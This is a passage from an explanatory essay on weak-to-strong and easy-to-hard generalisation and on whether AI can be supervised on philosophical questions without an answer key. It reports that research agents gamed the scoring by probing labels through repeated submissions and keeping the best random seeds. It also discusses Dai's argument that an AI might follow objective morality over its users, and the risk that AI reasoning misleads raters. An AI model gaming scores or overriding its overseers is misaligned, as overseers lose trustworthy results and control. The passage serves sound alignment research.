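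One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the weak label as evidence of uncertain quality. The strong model first estimates which reply is better, before any training. Suppose that it gives reply A an 80% chance, but the supervisor, who is right 60% of the time on such cases, chooses B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%,

so the method mostly overrules the label. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time, the probability would fall to 31% and the label would prevail. Nobody gives the method these reliabilities. It estimates them from signs such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model keeps its opinion when the two replies swap places.

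When the researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. The untrained model's preferences between the replies were too weak. In the example, if the initial estimate were 50% instead of 80%, A's probability would be 40%, the same as from the weak label alone. The researchers suspect that they asked the model for its preferences in the wrong way, by making it choose immediately, without reasoning.

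The 0.97 also calls for some caution, because the agents could submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times. Some worked out correct labels by changing one answer and checking whether PGR rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they needed neither the supervisor nor the student. Performance on new datasets is better evidence. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where the student's initial guesses were poor.

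Some researchers have dropped the supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a method that uses no outside labels. It matched training on correct answers on two benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of common misconceptions, and did better than training on crowd workers' preferences in a test of helpfulness and harmlessness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) argues that such benchmarks are too favourable to these methods. In realistic data, a model may represent some other feature more strongly than truth, one answer may be much more common than the other, and the model may be unable to answer some questions. A method that looks for a clear division in the model's judgements could then find the wrong division, or find one on questions the model cannot answer.

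By 2026 researchers could close almost all of the gap between two small models on a benchmark, but the one reported attempt to apply a leading method to a production model had no measurable effect.

### Learning from questions that people have mastered

A supervisor who is unreliable on hard questions may be reliable on easy ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, therefore trained models only on easy questions with correct labels and tested them on hard ones. For example, they tested generalization from science questions for school years 3–5 to those for year 8, from high-school to college problems, and from arithmetic with two or three steps to arithmetic with at least six.

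Their measure resembles PGR but uses a different starting point:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained).

Each term is the score on the hard questions of a model trained on easy questions, hard questions or neither. Scores of 58%, 60% and 50% respectively give 80%. The measure shows the problem in the chess example, where a student score of 30%, a ceiling of 50% and an untrained score of 35% would give −33%.

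Hase and colleagues usually found values between 70% and 100%. They suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, however hard the questions are. Training on easy examples could work better than training on hard ones when the hard labels contained more errors or cost more to collect. Both problems are common in specialised fields, and the paper cites evidence that people who have or are studying for a PhD get up to 40% of some physics questions wrong. But performance may begin to fall when the difference in difficulty between the training and test questions is large enough.

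Burns and colleagues saw such a limit in chess. Models trained on easy puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as the untrained model or slightly worse.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, transferred the ability to judge solutions, rather than produce them, from easy problems to hard ones. They argue that checking a solution is easier than finding one, so a model that learned to check solutions to easy problems might still be useful on hard ones. They used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained an evaluator on levels 1–3, using labels for individual steps as well as final answers, and had it score solutions at all five levels.

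The scores can change the result of a vote. Suppose three attempted solutions give the answer 12 and two give 15. In a simple majority vote, 12 wins. If the evaluator scores the first three at 0.2 each and the other two at 0.8 each, the weighted totals are 0.6 for 12 and 1.6 for 15, so 15 wins.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% this way. Similar models, also trained only on easy problems, reached 43–46% by majority vote, but with 256 attempts. When Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator as a reward in reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for a model of the same size trained to imitate solutions from all five levels. All these scores cover both easy and hard problems.

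This approach avoids unreliable labels, but it assumes that the same standard applies to easy and hard cases. That is true in mathematics, where a step that divides by zero is wrong however hard the problem is. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes* argues that the usual benchmarks are too favourable to easy-to-hard methods as well, so it includes them in its tests.

### When nobody holds the answer key

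All these experiments require correct answers. Burns and colleagues used them to train the ceiling model, to score the students and, during development, to see which methods worked. They acknowledge that nobody will have such answers for tasks that people cannot evaluate. They kept their largest model and about half of the language datasets out of development to limit this advantage.

Four of their language datasets are about ethics, with questions such as whether an excuse is valid. The answer key for these datasets records somebody's judgements, so a high PGR means that the student agrees with those judgements, which may be wrong. Wen, Qiu and colleagues restrict their claim about automated research to "outcome-gradable" problems, where a score can measure success. They hope that a general solution to weak supervision would help with other problems too. But PGR can't be calculated for questions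 without correct answers, because nobody can train a ceiling model on them.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, argues in *The argument from philosophical difficulty* (2019) that the outcome of developing advanced AI may depend on philosophical problems that people have not solved. With an unsolved problem in mathematics, people agree on what would count as a proof. With a forecast that can't be checked today, events will eventually show whether it was right. But people have neither an answer nor an agreed way to recognise one for a question such as how to weigh the number of future people against how well they live. As the gambling experiments suggested, some people may not even have a view until someone asks.

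Dai calls the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress metaphilosophy. He thinks people understand the methods of science much better than those of philosophy, so he doubts that training methods which succeed in one will happen to succeed in the other. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he estimates from the slow progress of related fields that solving metaphilosophy may take several decades at least, which is part of his case for a long pause in AI development. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses among other subjects whether AI systems' philosophical competence must lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. One reason to expect a lag is that developers can reward correct code and proofs much more easily than good judgement about values.

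A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* objects that metaphilosophy is so broad that thinking hard about any problem eventually leads to it. Someone could also deny that there is a correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct preferences. Then there would be no hidden answer to find, but people would still have to decide which ways of reasoning they would let a machine adopt.

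### Deliberation, small steps and human decisions

One response is to teach a system how people deliberate instead of what they conclude. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* argues that people may care about extending their concepts in a particular way because that way is their own, even if it is not objectively correct. The system would then only have to reason in a way that people would endorse, rather than find the true answer. But the essay acknowledges that we may not clearly know what our method of reasoning is. A developer could have people rate individual steps of an argument, as Sun and colleagues' evaluator rates steps of a proof, but philosophers often disagree about the steps too.

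Weak-to-strong generalisation may not correct the raters' mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, since they learn from human text. Such models would easily imitate human errors, and students in their experiments gained almost nothing when errors were easy to imitate.

Dai argues in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* that philosophical competence would also keep a system from being completely committed to human values or intentions. A philosophically competent system should be uncertain about the nature of values, so it should take seriously the possibility that an objective morality exists. If one does, the system might have a duty to follow it instead of its users. This argument depends on Dai's assumption that a system's philosophical beliefs can influence what it does.

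A second reply is to extend human judgement by small steps. People train a system slightly more capable than they are, that system helps to train the next, and so on. Burns and colleagues tried this with two models of intermediate size. It considerably improved the largest students in chess, but helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all with preferences. The researchers could compare each model's chess moves with the best ones, whereas errors on questions of value could accumulate unnoticed. If each step preserved 95% of the judgements that people would endorse after careful thought, and nothing restored the rest, about 60% would remain after ten steps.

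Without an answer key, developers might look for agreement between AI systems. In another interview by Forethought, Matthew Adelstein, who writes on ethics, discusses training systems to reason by different principles and checking whether they reach the same conclusions. He also discusses tests that AI systems design for one another, although his interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubts that repeated self-evaluation works as well as the plan requires. Agreement would be more convincing if the systems had learned from different sources. Systems trained on the same human writing could agree because they learned the same mistakes from it, just as several raters can believe the same false sentence.

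The third reply leaves the decisions to people. In response to Dai's 2019 argument, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that he was most optimistic about this approach, though very uncertain. He suggested that if developers can build systems that do what their overseers intend, and enough overseers care about philosophical questions, people may solve those questions themselves. The approach does not require a machine to find answers that nobody can check, and it lets people change their minds if earlier decisions remain reversible. But it still depends on human judgement, which Dai fears AI systems could manipulate. The raters in Jain and colleagues' study became less accurate when they saw an AI system's reasoning for a wrong verdict. People deciding questions of value could be misled in the same way, and they would have no answer key to reveal the mistake.
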